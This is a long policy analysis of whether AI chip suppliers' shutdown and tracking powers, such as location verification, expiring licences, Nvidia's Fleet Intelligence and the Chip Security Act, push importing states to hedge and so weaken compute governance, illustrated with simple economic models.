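# Do supplier shutdown powers push importing states to hedge, and does the hedging weaken compute governance?

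## What a supplier can switch off, and how an importer can respond

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the chips and data centres it needs. Governments track this hardware, restrict who may buy it, or both. Most countries buy their AI chips (processors built to train and run large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs), cloud computing and most capable models from firms in one or two states, above all the United States. A supplier state, meaning one with legal authority over those firms, can therefore monitor an importing state's use of AI and also stop it, which is called a shutdown power. Supporters see this power as a way to enforce rules on dangerous AI. Critics expect importers to protect themselves by buying elsewhere, which would put them beyond the supplier's oversight.

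Hardware lends itself to this kind of control because nobody can copy a chip the way they copy data or code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs draw enough power to be detectable, export controls can keep advanced chips from a buyer, and the number of arithmetic operations in a run is a measurable proxy for the model's capabilities. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to TSMC in chip fabrication, Nvidia in chip design, and the Dutch firm ASML in the machines that print circuits on silicon. It cites an estimate that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them leaves nearly all chips unaffected.

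Governments already regulate AI through computing power. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But developers report their own training figures, and, as Ansari points out, export controls alone don't let a regulator check where a chip goes after its sale. Most proposals for governance through hardware aim to give regulators a way to check.

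### The four routes

The plainest way to stop supply is to refuse new sales, as the United States does today. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington allows Nvidia's H200 chip into China only case by case, and that a bill before Congress would bar the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The United States also restricts sales to countries that are not rivals. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that rules the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers at higher risk of passing chips on. Refusing new sales limits an importer's growth but does not affect its installed base, the chips it already owns and runs.

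Withdrawing updates and spare parts does affect chips already in use, but slowly. A chip keeps computing without new drivers or firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), but its security holes stay open, newer software may stop supporting it, and the owner has no replacement for a board that fails. A vendor needs no special mechanism for this, since it only has to stop providing support. The MATCH Act, another bill before Congress, would extend this approach to chip-making machines by requiring ASML and similar firms to get US permission to service restricted tools in China. Faisal reports that negotiators softened this from an outright ban.

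A provider can immediately cut off access to a cloud service or hosted model by closing the customer's account, because the provider owns the machines. The customer keeps at most its own data. Any foreign firm that hosts a service has this power, and the suspension of two frontier models in June 2026 was an example of its use. The power does not extend to open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their files and the maker cannot withdraw the copies.

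Remote disablement, the narrowest power, means making chips that have already been delivered stop working or slow down. No AI chip on sale is publicly known to allow it. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that when some policymakers suggested building it in, Nvidia replied in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. An importer has to take much of that on trust, since proving that a complex chip contains no hidden function is far harder than finding one. As of December 2026, the first three powers exist for AI chips, while remote disablement is something that some researchers propose and some buyers suspect already exists.

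Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chip-making machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The report is about the machines, so it isn't evidence that finished AI chips can be switched off remotely.

### Checking location by signal delay

Much of the argument about disablement is really about a weaker device, location verification, which shows what country a chip is in but cannot switch it off. Satellite positioning is a poor fit, since the signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives an account from Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. In outline, a check runs like this:

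1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a message that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and notes the time *t* that the round trip took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond.

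Each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 150 km between the server and the chip. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur. If a signed reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km of the server, and the Chinese mainland is far outside that circle. When several servers at known locations test the chip, it must be where their circles overlap.

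A fast reply to the test proves that the chip is nearby, because its owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away but cannot make it look nearer. A slow reply may mean smuggling or just a congested network. The proof holds only if the secret key stays in the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to sign replies while the chip worked in China.

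Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light, and network equipment adds delay, so the circle is always bigger than it needs to be. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the resulting precision at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy paper in favour of the checks, gives about 50 miles. Both figures are precise enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

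The method is cheap and has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Transformer cites estimates from Grunewald's institute that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the method would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

A location check leaves the chip running wherever it is, but its advocates have not always treated it separately from disablement. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location reports could let companies keep selling to third countries, and in the same sentence they mention deactivating chips found in export-controlled countries. An importer who reads that has some reason to see location tracking as a first step toward remote shutdown.

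### A licence that expires

The most developed idea for remote disablement is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. Ansari describes a version by James Petrie, a compute-security researcher at the Future of Life Institute. The designer scatters small security blocks across the chip, and each block controls some piece of logic that the chip cannot do without. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The licence would then work in a cycle:

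1. Each block leaves the factory with the licence issuer's public key in permanent memory and with an allowance of computation.
2. Every authorised computation reduces the allowance.
3. Before the allowance runs out, the block generates a fresh random number, and the owner passes it to the issuer.
4. The issuer signs a new licence that contains this number. The block checks the signature and refills the allowance. Nobody can use an old licence twice, because the next number will be different.
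5. If no valid licence arrives, the allowance reaches zero and the block shuts off the logic it controls.

Under this scheme the issuer disables a chip by not renewing its allowance. Unplugging the chip from the network, which would defeat an ordinary remote kill signal, doesn't protect the owner because there is no signal to block. The issuer cannot stop a chip that still has allowance left, so the size of the allowance determines how long an importer has to respond. A week's worth gives a government little time to react, while two years' worth gives it time to find other suppliers. Whoever controls the signing key controls the chip, so some designs would divide the key among several parties.

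No manufacturer has fitted such a licence to an AI chip. Ansari rates all on-chip metering devices as needing further research, and cites one estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop them. It would then take another 4 years before enough chips in use had the feature, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Petrie's blocks are part of the silicon, so no update could add them to a chip that an importer already owns. A cheaper variant would adapt the performance counters already in the H100, adding logic to enforce a maximum. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined adversary, because the counters can be altered through firmware.

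### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Licensing is still only a proposal, but a commercial tracking tool is already in use. Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's free service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says these readings cover power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory and network errors, and driver and firmware versions. The service also checks each chip's integrity, daily or on demand. The chip produces signed measurements of its configuration, and Nvidia's servers compare them with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. The integrity check supports the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

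In its first announcement, Nvidia called the service "opt-in". It described the data as read-only, said the software could not modify a GPU's configuration or operation, and repeated that its GPUs contain no kill switches. Nvidia has published the monitoring agent's source code, so customers can confirm what the agent collects. This is a real safeguard, but customers cannot use that code to determine what the chip's firmware can do.

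Within a year the tool had a second purpose, supporting export-control audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report in November 2026 that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all non-US neoclouds, young cloud firms that specialise in AI, to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. The tool confirms which Nvidia products a provider holds and where they are, so that the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It estimates location partly from communications delay, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains.

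The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, about the number O'Gara and colleagues give for a single leading developer's training, so most of the world's AI chips are still outside it. The requirement doesn't create any power to disable a chip, but it does show how a supplier can change the terms after the sale has begun. An importer who accepted a voluntary maintenance tool in the spring could reasonably wonder what the next version will do.

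Early reactions from the trade were mixed. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the new export rules risked "vilifying an entire region", but he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. A government worried about its autonomy may judge that trade-off differently from a reseller, who wants shipments to go through.

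### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would put a legal duty behind checks of this sort. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a companion bill followed in the House. In a July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the main duties are these:

- Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require location verification for advanced AI chips before export. On-site audits, certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, and signal-delay checks would all qualify.
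- Exporters with a licence must promptly report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone has tampered with it.
- The department must study stronger mechanisms, and must later require any that it finds appropriate.

It may also keep a register of each chip's location and user.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 keeps the one-year deadline and calls for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a short critique by a self-described non-specialist, Rehman (2026) makes a sensible objection to the audit option. The bill provides for periodic inspections, and an owner who can guess the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

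Both camps cite the draft's clause about kill switches, but it is weaker than its supporters suggest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund maintains that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the July 2025 wording, nothing in the Act shall be construed "as directing the Secretary of Commerce" to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The Act therefore does not order the department to require kill switches, but it also does not stop a manufacturer from building one or another law from requiring one. An earlier passage, which the draft appears to strike out, would have had the department study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The deletion supports the sponsors' claim that they want only tracking, but a wary importer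 can also see from it that the idea was once in the bill.

The Act is close to passing but is not yet law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to include it and two other China-focused measures in the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the measures needed to be included, according to Faisal, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

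### How importers can hedge

Hedging means paying now to lose less from a cut-off later. An importer can stockpile chips and parts, find a second foreign supplier, build its own chips, or buy smuggled ones. It can also run open-weight models on its own machines in case it loses access to a hosted model. Each of these measures protects against only some of the ways a supplier can cut it off.

| Hedge | Sales refused | Updates and spares withdrawn | Cloud or model access ended | Chips disabled remotely |
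|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Buys time | Buys time, if it includes parts | Helps if the importer has models to run | No help if the stored chips have the same mechanism |
| Second foreign supplier | Helps | Helps with new equipment only | Helps | Helps, unless that supplier has a similar power |
| Domestic chips | Helps | Helps, if the factory's own tools stay in service | Helps if the importer has models to run | Helps |
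| Smuggled chips | Helps | No help | Helps if the importer has models to run | No help if the chips need a licence |
| Open-weight models | No help | No help | Helps | No help |

Only switching suppliers or producing domestically does much to protect an importer from remote disablement, and these are also the slowest and most expensive options. Stockpiling helps only if the importer buys before the disabling mechanism becomes standard, so even a proposal to introduce the mechanism could prompt importers to buy earlier.

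Smuggling is the hedge with the best-known numbers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled into China in 2024. Those buyers were getting around an existing refusal to sell, so the figure doesn't measure how importers respond to the fear of a future shutdown.

Importers can fear a shutdown mechanism that does not exist. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the tracking bill appeared, although neither the bill nor a signal-delay check requires a kill switch. The argument that shutdown powers defeat themselves has four steps. First, a shutdown power, whether real, proposed or only suspected, makes importers afraid. Second, they change what they buy because of that fear. Third, the new purchases fall outside the supplier's oversight. Fourth, the oversight lost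 is worth more than the power added.

The argument fails if any step fails. Importers may fear a shutdown but have no other supplier, or they may hedge by stockpiling chips that the supplier can still track. The last step also depends on how many chips escape oversight. Suppose that oversight of each chip is worth *v* without the shutdown power and *v* + *g* with it, and that a share *s* of an importer's chips escapes all oversight because of the power. The power reduces the total value of oversight when (1 − *s*)(*v* + *g*) < *v*, or equivalently when *s* > *g* / (*v* + *g*). If the power makes oversight of each chip a quarter more valuable, the total falls once more than a fifth of the chips escape. Chips that the importer would have bought elsewhere anyway do not count towards that fifth.

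## The case that shutdown powers drive importers away

Critics of shutdown powers expect importers to fear them and therefore change what they buy. Economists and political scientists had explained both reactions in general terms long before anyone proposed putting controls inside AI chips.

### Dependence as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a state gains power over trading partners that cannot easily replace it. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) quotes his rule that smaller countries should keep any one great power from taking too large a share of their trade. Hirschman also designed a measure of this danger, now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's share. An importer that buys all its AI chips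 from one country scores 1. If it moves a tenth of its purchases to a second country, it scores 0.82, and if it splits them evenly between the two, it scores 0.5. On this view, a country may hedge out of ordinary prudence, without any grievance against its supplier.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the idea in 2019 under the name "weaponized interdependence". Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it against others. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or refuse passage, which they call the chokepoint effect. Location verification is a small example of the panopticon effect, and remote disablement is an example of the chokepoint effect.

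Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* applies the theory to AI. The hub is chip design, where Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the world market at 70% to 95%. In August 2020 Washington used its position in the chip industry to restrict sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, of foreign-made chips that relied on American software or technology. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea risked losing American software and equipment if they kept supplying Huawei. A country can therefore face a cut-off over a dispute it is not part of.

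### What a threat is worth

Clayton and his co-authors turned these ideas into a mathematical model. It has one dominant supplier, the hegemon, and many other countries whose firms use the hegemon's product alongside a home-made alternative. Events run in three stages:

1. Each government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms, knowing that the hegemon may make threats later.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A firm that accepts must do something costly, such as paying money, changing its purchases or going along with a political demand. A firm that refuses loses everything the hegemon controls.
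3. Firms produce with whatever inputs they still have.

Let *V* be a firm's profit with access to the hegemon's product, *V*° its profit without access, and *T* the cost to the firm of what the hegemon demands. The firm accepts if *V* − *T* is at least *V*°, so the hegemon's power, meaning the most it can demand, is *V* − *V*°. If the hegemon demands that much, the firm is left with *V*°, the same profit it would earn if it were cut off.

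Suppose a firm earns 10 with American chips and 4 with the best chips it could get elsewhere. The hegemon can demand up to 6. If American chips improve and the firm's profit rises to 12, the hegemon can demand 8 and the firm still keeps 4. But if the alternative improves enough to earn the firm 7, the firm keeps 7. This is why a government might pay for domestic chips that its firms would rather not use.

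The hegemon wants the gap to be wide, and economies of scale widen it. In the model, the hegemon's product improves as more firms worldwide use it, and a home alternative improves as more firms at home use it. Each firm that adopts the hegemon's product therefore improves it and takes a user away from the alternative. The hegemon has an incentive to speed this up, for instance by subsidising its exports or by making access conditional on buying less from local rivals. Clayton and colleagues call the result hyper-globalisation, because the world comes to depend on the hegemon more than is efficient.

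AI chips have economies of scale too. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a 2025 analysis from a Washington think tank, puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million for one recent generation of manufacturing technology, with projections above $700 million for the next. A firm with most of the world's customers can spread that cost over far more sales than a newcomer can.

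### Why hedging spreads

A government uses anti-coercion policy to reduce in advance what the hegemon can later demand. It can restrict the hegemon's product, subsidise the home alternative, or both. In the simplest version of the model, the best policy is to subsidise the alternative and ban the hegemon's product. If the hegemon is going to take the whole gap, the country ends up with *V*° whether or not it uses the product, and using it only weakens the alternative on which *V*° depends. When every country reasons this way, the hegemon loses all its customers and all its power, and the other countries are worse off than if nobody had been able to make threats.

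Clayton and his co-authors describe this result as stark, but their fuller model predicts only a tendency to pull away. In that model, a country's best policy is to do nothing if its efforts cannot make its alternative better or cheaper, because a subsidy would then cost money without changing *V*°.

Hedging by one country also affects the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) describe a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each departure makes the shared system less attractive to the countries that remain. In an invented example, ten importers share a system that is worth 10 to each of them when all ten belong, 9 when nine belong, and so on. Their home alternatives are worth 9.5, 8.5, 7.5 and so on down to 0.5. Without threats, everyone stays, because 10 exceeds even the best alternative. Now the hegemon makes a demand that reduces the value of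 membership by 1 for each member. Membership is then worth 9, so the importer with the 9.5 alternative leaves. That lowers the value of membership to 8, and the importer with the 8.5 alternative leaves. This continues until the system is empty, and the total value that the ten receive has dropped from 100 to 50. Each departure made sense for the government that left, but none of them accounted for the harm to the rest.

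The example fits payment networks, the paper's main application, better than it fits chips. A payment system is useless without other members, but an AI chip computes just as fast if nobody else owns one. Chip buyers do benefit when others buy chips too, through lower prices and more compatible software, but this benefit is less direct, so the loop should be weaker.

The hegemon can avoid some of this by limiting itself. Clayton and his co-authors prove that, in the simple model, it does better by committing to take only a small fraction of *V* than by making no commitment. The firm in the earlier example earns 10 with American chips and could earn 7 with a subsidised alternative. If its government expects the hegemon to take everything above 7, the government has no reason to keep the firm on American chips, and the hegemon gets nothing once the firm switches. If the hegemon had committed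 to taking no more than a fifth, it would collect 2, the firm would keep 8, and the government would have no reason to ban American chips.

### Why a small alternative matters

An importer does not have to replace its supplier to escape most of the threat. When the hegemon withdraws its products, the price of a country's imported supplies rises in the model by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *ω*))^(1 / (*σ* − 1)),

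where *ω* is the share of those imports that the hegemon controls. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers, and a higher number means easier switching. Clayton and his co-authors use 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods. With those values, the formula gives these price increases:

| Share the hegemon controls | Hard to switch (*σ* = 1.78) | Easy to switch (*σ* = 6) |
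|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 47 times | 1.8 times |

When switching suppliers is hard, a fall in the hegemon's share from 90% to 80% cuts the price increase by more than half. The paper concludes that a rival with a tenth of the market lets a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. The rival does not gain the power that the hegemon loses, because the importer can now play the two off against each other. When switching is easy, the hegemon has little power even before it loses market share.

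These estimates use 2019 data on finance and on trade in goods and other services, not AI chips. Nobody has established whether switching chip suppliers is hard or easy. Kellerman's range for Nvidia's market share would put the price increase between 4.7 and 47 times if switching is hard, but below 2 times if it is easy. The formula also leaves out domestic production, which reduces the harm to a country that has any.

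If this argument is right, hedging weakens compute governance more than the arithmetic at the end of the previous section suggests. There, a shutdown power added *g* to the value *v* of overseeing each chip, and hedging removed a share of the chips from oversight. But a country with a workable second supplier has less to fear from a cut-off, so hedging also reduces *g*. If a tenth of the chips escape oversight and the threat no longer deters the owners of the rest, the supplier has less oversight than before it acquired the power.

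### When hedging pays

A government deciding whether to hedge can compare the cost with the loss it would avoid. Suppose that a programme to produce domestic chips costs *c* a year and would save a share *s* of the loss *L* from a cut-off. If a cut-off has probability *p* in any given year, the programme saves *p* × *s* × *L* a year on average. It pays for itself when

*p* > *c* / (*sL*).

An importer with *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.6 would lose 3 from a ban on new sales, since it would stop growing but could keep running the chips it has. The programme is worthwhile only if the importer puts the annual chance of a ban above 1/1.8, or 56%. The importer would lose 8 if its installed base were remotely disabled, so the programme is worthwhile if it puts the annual chance of disablement above 1/4.8, or 21%.

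These numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference applies generally. Disablement deprives an importer of chips it has already paid for and every service that runs on them, while a sales ban deprives it of chips it hoped to buy. An importer might therefore accept years of uncertainty about future sales but still object to a shutdown switch in machines it owns.

An importer faces both risks at once, so adding even a small one can make the programme worth its cost. Suppose the importer puts the chance of a sales ban at 30% a year. The programme then saves 0.54 a year on average, which doesn't cover its cost of 1. If the supplier then builds an off switch into its chips, and the importer puts the chance of its use at 10% a year, the average saving rises by 0.48 to 1.02, and the importer goes ahead.

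The same calculation can favour the switch. A supplier that can deal with misuse after a sale may be more willing to sell, and supporters of hardware controls count on this. If the switch lowers the chance of a sales ban from 30% to 20%, the importer drops the programme because it saves only 0.84 a year in total.

Even the lower threshold, a 21% chance each year, amounts to a shutdown about once every five years, and an American ally would have to be very pessimistic to expect that. The argument applies better to states on bad terms with the supplier, or to those with much more to lose. If a shutdown also stopped banks, hospitals and air defences, raising the loss from 8 to 40, the threshold would fall to about 4%.

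### The argument as critics of chip controls make it

Castro made an early version of this argument about AI chips in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* in March 2024, shortly after two American research organisations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, had proposed chips that need periodic licences. In Castro's hypothetical example, Nvidia sells 10,000 GPUs to an Indian company, the company passes them to a Chinese firm, and Nvidia or the US government refuses to renew the licences. Castro objects that users everywhere would then worry that Washington could unilaterally shut down their computing clusters, and would be paying for a feature that doesn't benefit them. Castro expects even close allies to find this hard to accept.

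Castro objects much less to another of RAND's proposals, the "fixed set", under which each chip can communicate only with certain other chips. An exporter could then sell small clusters that buyers couldn't combine into a supercomputer. The model helps explain why this is easier to accept, since the buyer knows about the limit before paying and the limit gives the supplier nothing to withdraw later.

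The best-known statement of the case is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from August 2025. Nvidia warned that kill switches would create a risk from hackers and "fracture trust in U.S. technology". It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can wipe remotely, because that feature is optional and the owner controls it.

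Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an American encryption device for telephone calls and data. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which also opposes mandatory tracking, the National Security Agency developed the chip in 1993 with a "Law Enforcement Access Field" so that the government could decrypt what users sent. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a serious flaw in that field. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, the center says, and political support for it collapsed.

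The comparison with Clipper is useful but imperfect. The researcher, Matt Blaze, showed that a user could forge the access field and keep the encryption while locking the government out. This suggests that owners might defeat a control, but it shows less clearly that hackers could get in. Buyers could also refuse Clipper easily because other ways of encrypting calls and messages existed, while someone who refuses an Nvidia chip today gives up much more. CSIS adds that European and Asian firms promoted rival products by advertising their privacy and that American companies lost business, but it gives no figures.

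CSIS expects something similar with AI chips. It argues that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more easily companies elsewhere can market themselves as neutral. It says France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain even without better technology. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law adds China as another possible supplier. CSIS was writing about the Chip Security Act, so its warning covers location checks as well as shutdown switches. It also reports the supporters' reply that location checks don't affect a chip's performance or collect user data. The prediction is weakest on who would supply the chips. CSIS names no European or Israeli company with a product that could replace Nvidia's, and buyers who distrust a chip will still buy it if they have no alternative.

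Kellerman is more concerned with power than with market share. The essay responds to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that chips check their own location and deactivate or limit themselves if moved to an unauthorised area. They say this would keep AI chips from rogue actors, and that even bitter rivals would want it. Kellerman replies that, whatever its purpose, tracking combined with remote disablement would be an "enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". The US government could demand location data from exporters and, in a war, order them to switch off an enemy's chips. Other countries have to consider what a future administration might do with the mechanism, and they can infer little about that from its proposers' good intentions.

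Kellerman also recognizes that the power lasts only as long as American firms dominate chip design. If China develops a real alternative, the leverage disappears. Clayton and his co-authors reach the same conclusion with their formula.

### Nvidia's stake in the argument

Nvidia sells chips abroad and would lose sales if a control put buyers off, so its predictions about lost trust should be discounted somewhat. Its industry has already given conflicting accounts of chip tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. In an interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite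 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia's recent conduct is better evidence than Foster's recollection. In its 2025 post, Nvidia defended monitoring software that runs "with the user's knowledge and consent". When it announced in November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence would become compulsory for non-US neoclouds, it also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites to make sure its products stay where they are allowed to be. If Nvidia had expected tracking to drive these customers away, it would have been slower to impose it. But the US government was scrutinising Nvidia's compliance with export controls at the time, and the company may have decided that offending Washington would hurt it more than losing some buyers. The American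 reseller in Malaysia who spoke to Martin called the new export rules "another hurdle" and planned to keep buying.

All of this concerns tracking. Nvidia still opposes kill switches as strongly as before, and its willingness to track chips provides little evidence of how customers would react to a supplier that could turn the chips off.

### Suspicion without a switch

No AI chip on sale is known to have a kill switch, so for now any fear of one must come from proposals and suspicion. Nvidia acknowledged in its post that some people suspect such switches already exist. The critics' argument already applies if suspicion alone changes what importers buy; otherwise it is a forecast of how they would respond to a real switch.

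Critics often cite the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. In 2025, rumours spread that the US military could disable it remotely. Kellerman says no such switch exists, but quotes reporting by Farrell and Newman on why the rumour worried people. The jet needs constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data, and a former US defence official told Farrell and Newman that all of it passes through the United States, which can block it. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered or backed away from buying the jet. It says their reasons included rising costs, a wish for autonomy and American control through embedded software, so we cannot tell from this case how much the rumour mattered. Even without a remote switch, the United States can withhold updates and spare parts, and that power alone may have been enough to worry buyers.

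Castro points out that the Biden administration raised concerns that China might remotely access or disable cargo cranes in American ports and connected cars on American roads, without waiting for China to do so, and argues that other countries can be expected to treat American chips the same way. The example is a good one because it shows that even a government with enormous resources for inspecting equipment could not reassure itself. In July 2025, China likewise summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, although a summons is a political act and doesn't reveal what officials believed.

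The hedging threshold shows roughly how much suspicion would justify hedging. Let *q* be the chance that a hidden switch exists, and *r* the yearly chance that the supplier would use it if it exists, so that *p* = *q* × *r*. In the earlier example, the risk of disablement justified hedging when *p* was above 21%. An importer that puts *q* at 25% should therefore hedge only if it thinks the supplier is at least 83% likely to use the switch each year. If *q* is below 21%, hedging isn't justified even if the supplier would be certain to use the switch. With the larger loss of 40, though, the importer that puts *q* at 25% should hedge once *r* passes 17%. Suspicion alone is therefore most likely to persuade buyers for whom a shutdown would be catastrophic, such as armed forces and power grid operators, while an ordinary cloud company has much less reason to act on a rumour.

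If importers hedge against switches that don't exist, a supplier gains little by refusing to build one, since it cannot prove that its chips don't have one. The critics' case against building a switch therefore depends on a known switch causing more hedging than a rumoured one, which is plausible. Suppose an importer with a potential loss of 40 thinks the supplier is 10% likely to use a switch in any year if one exists. If it puts the chance that one exists at 25%, *p* is 2.5%, below the threshold of about 4%, and it doesn't hedge. If the supplier's government then passes a law requiring the switch, *p* rises to 10% and the importer starts looking for other chips.

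## The case that importers hedge for other reasons, or cannot hedge much

Importers may have started looking for other chips long before anyone proposed a shutdown switch, and they may find none worth buying. In either case, a switch would drive away fewer customers than critics expect. Supporters of hardware controls go further and argue that chips a supplier can locate would sell more widely, because governments would allow exports they now refuse.

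### Chip programmes older than the switch

China, the EU and India had all backed chip programmes before RAND and the Center for a New American Security proposed chips with expiring licences. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014. The EU-funded European Processor Initiative, which designs chips for European supercomputers, began in 2018, and India approved a semiconductor programme worth about $10 billion in 2021. These governments wanted factories, skilled jobs and military equipment free of foreign parts, and they would presumably still want them if nobody had proposed shutdown powers.

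The same ambition now extends to AI. *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes most countries as aspiring to "sovereign AI" that depends on neither the United States nor China. Some of their reasons have little to do with supply, such as wanting models that suit their own language and culture. Rhodium also judged that Washington already assumed export controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance, and accepted this drawback. Because Beijing had already decided to pursue self-reliance, a shutdown switch would give it little added reason to do so.

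When states make chips for these reasons, the resulting loss of oversight can't be blamed on a shutdown power. But a wish for independence usually includes some fear of being cut off, and supplier states could refuse new sales long before 2014. The older programmes therefore show that states want their own chips even when suppliers can't shut down the ones already sold, but not that states would want their own if no supplier could cut them off at all.

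Other motives can make a government more sensitive to a switch. In the earlier example, a domestic chip programme costing 1 a year became worthwhile once the annual chance of disablement passed 21%. Suppose the programme also brings jobs and military benefits worth 0.8 a year. Its protection against disablement then has to be worth only the remaining 0.2, and the threshold falls to about 4%. If the other benefits exceed 1, the government goes ahead regardless, and a switch can affect only how much it spends. The argument that older motives explain hedging is therefore convincing for China, which committed itself long ago, but much less so for a country that is close to deciding.

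### No other chips to buy

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says the alternative to American AI chips is "no AI chips", rather than Chinese ones. He worked on technology policy at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, as Washington built up its chip controls. *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, published by Tom's Hardware in spring 2026, includes his remark and an undated estimate from the market-research firm IDC that Nvidia takes 81% of the revenue from data-centre chips. Rivals such as AMD are also American, so the total American share is higher still, and a buyer who moves from Nvidia to AMD still depends on Washington.

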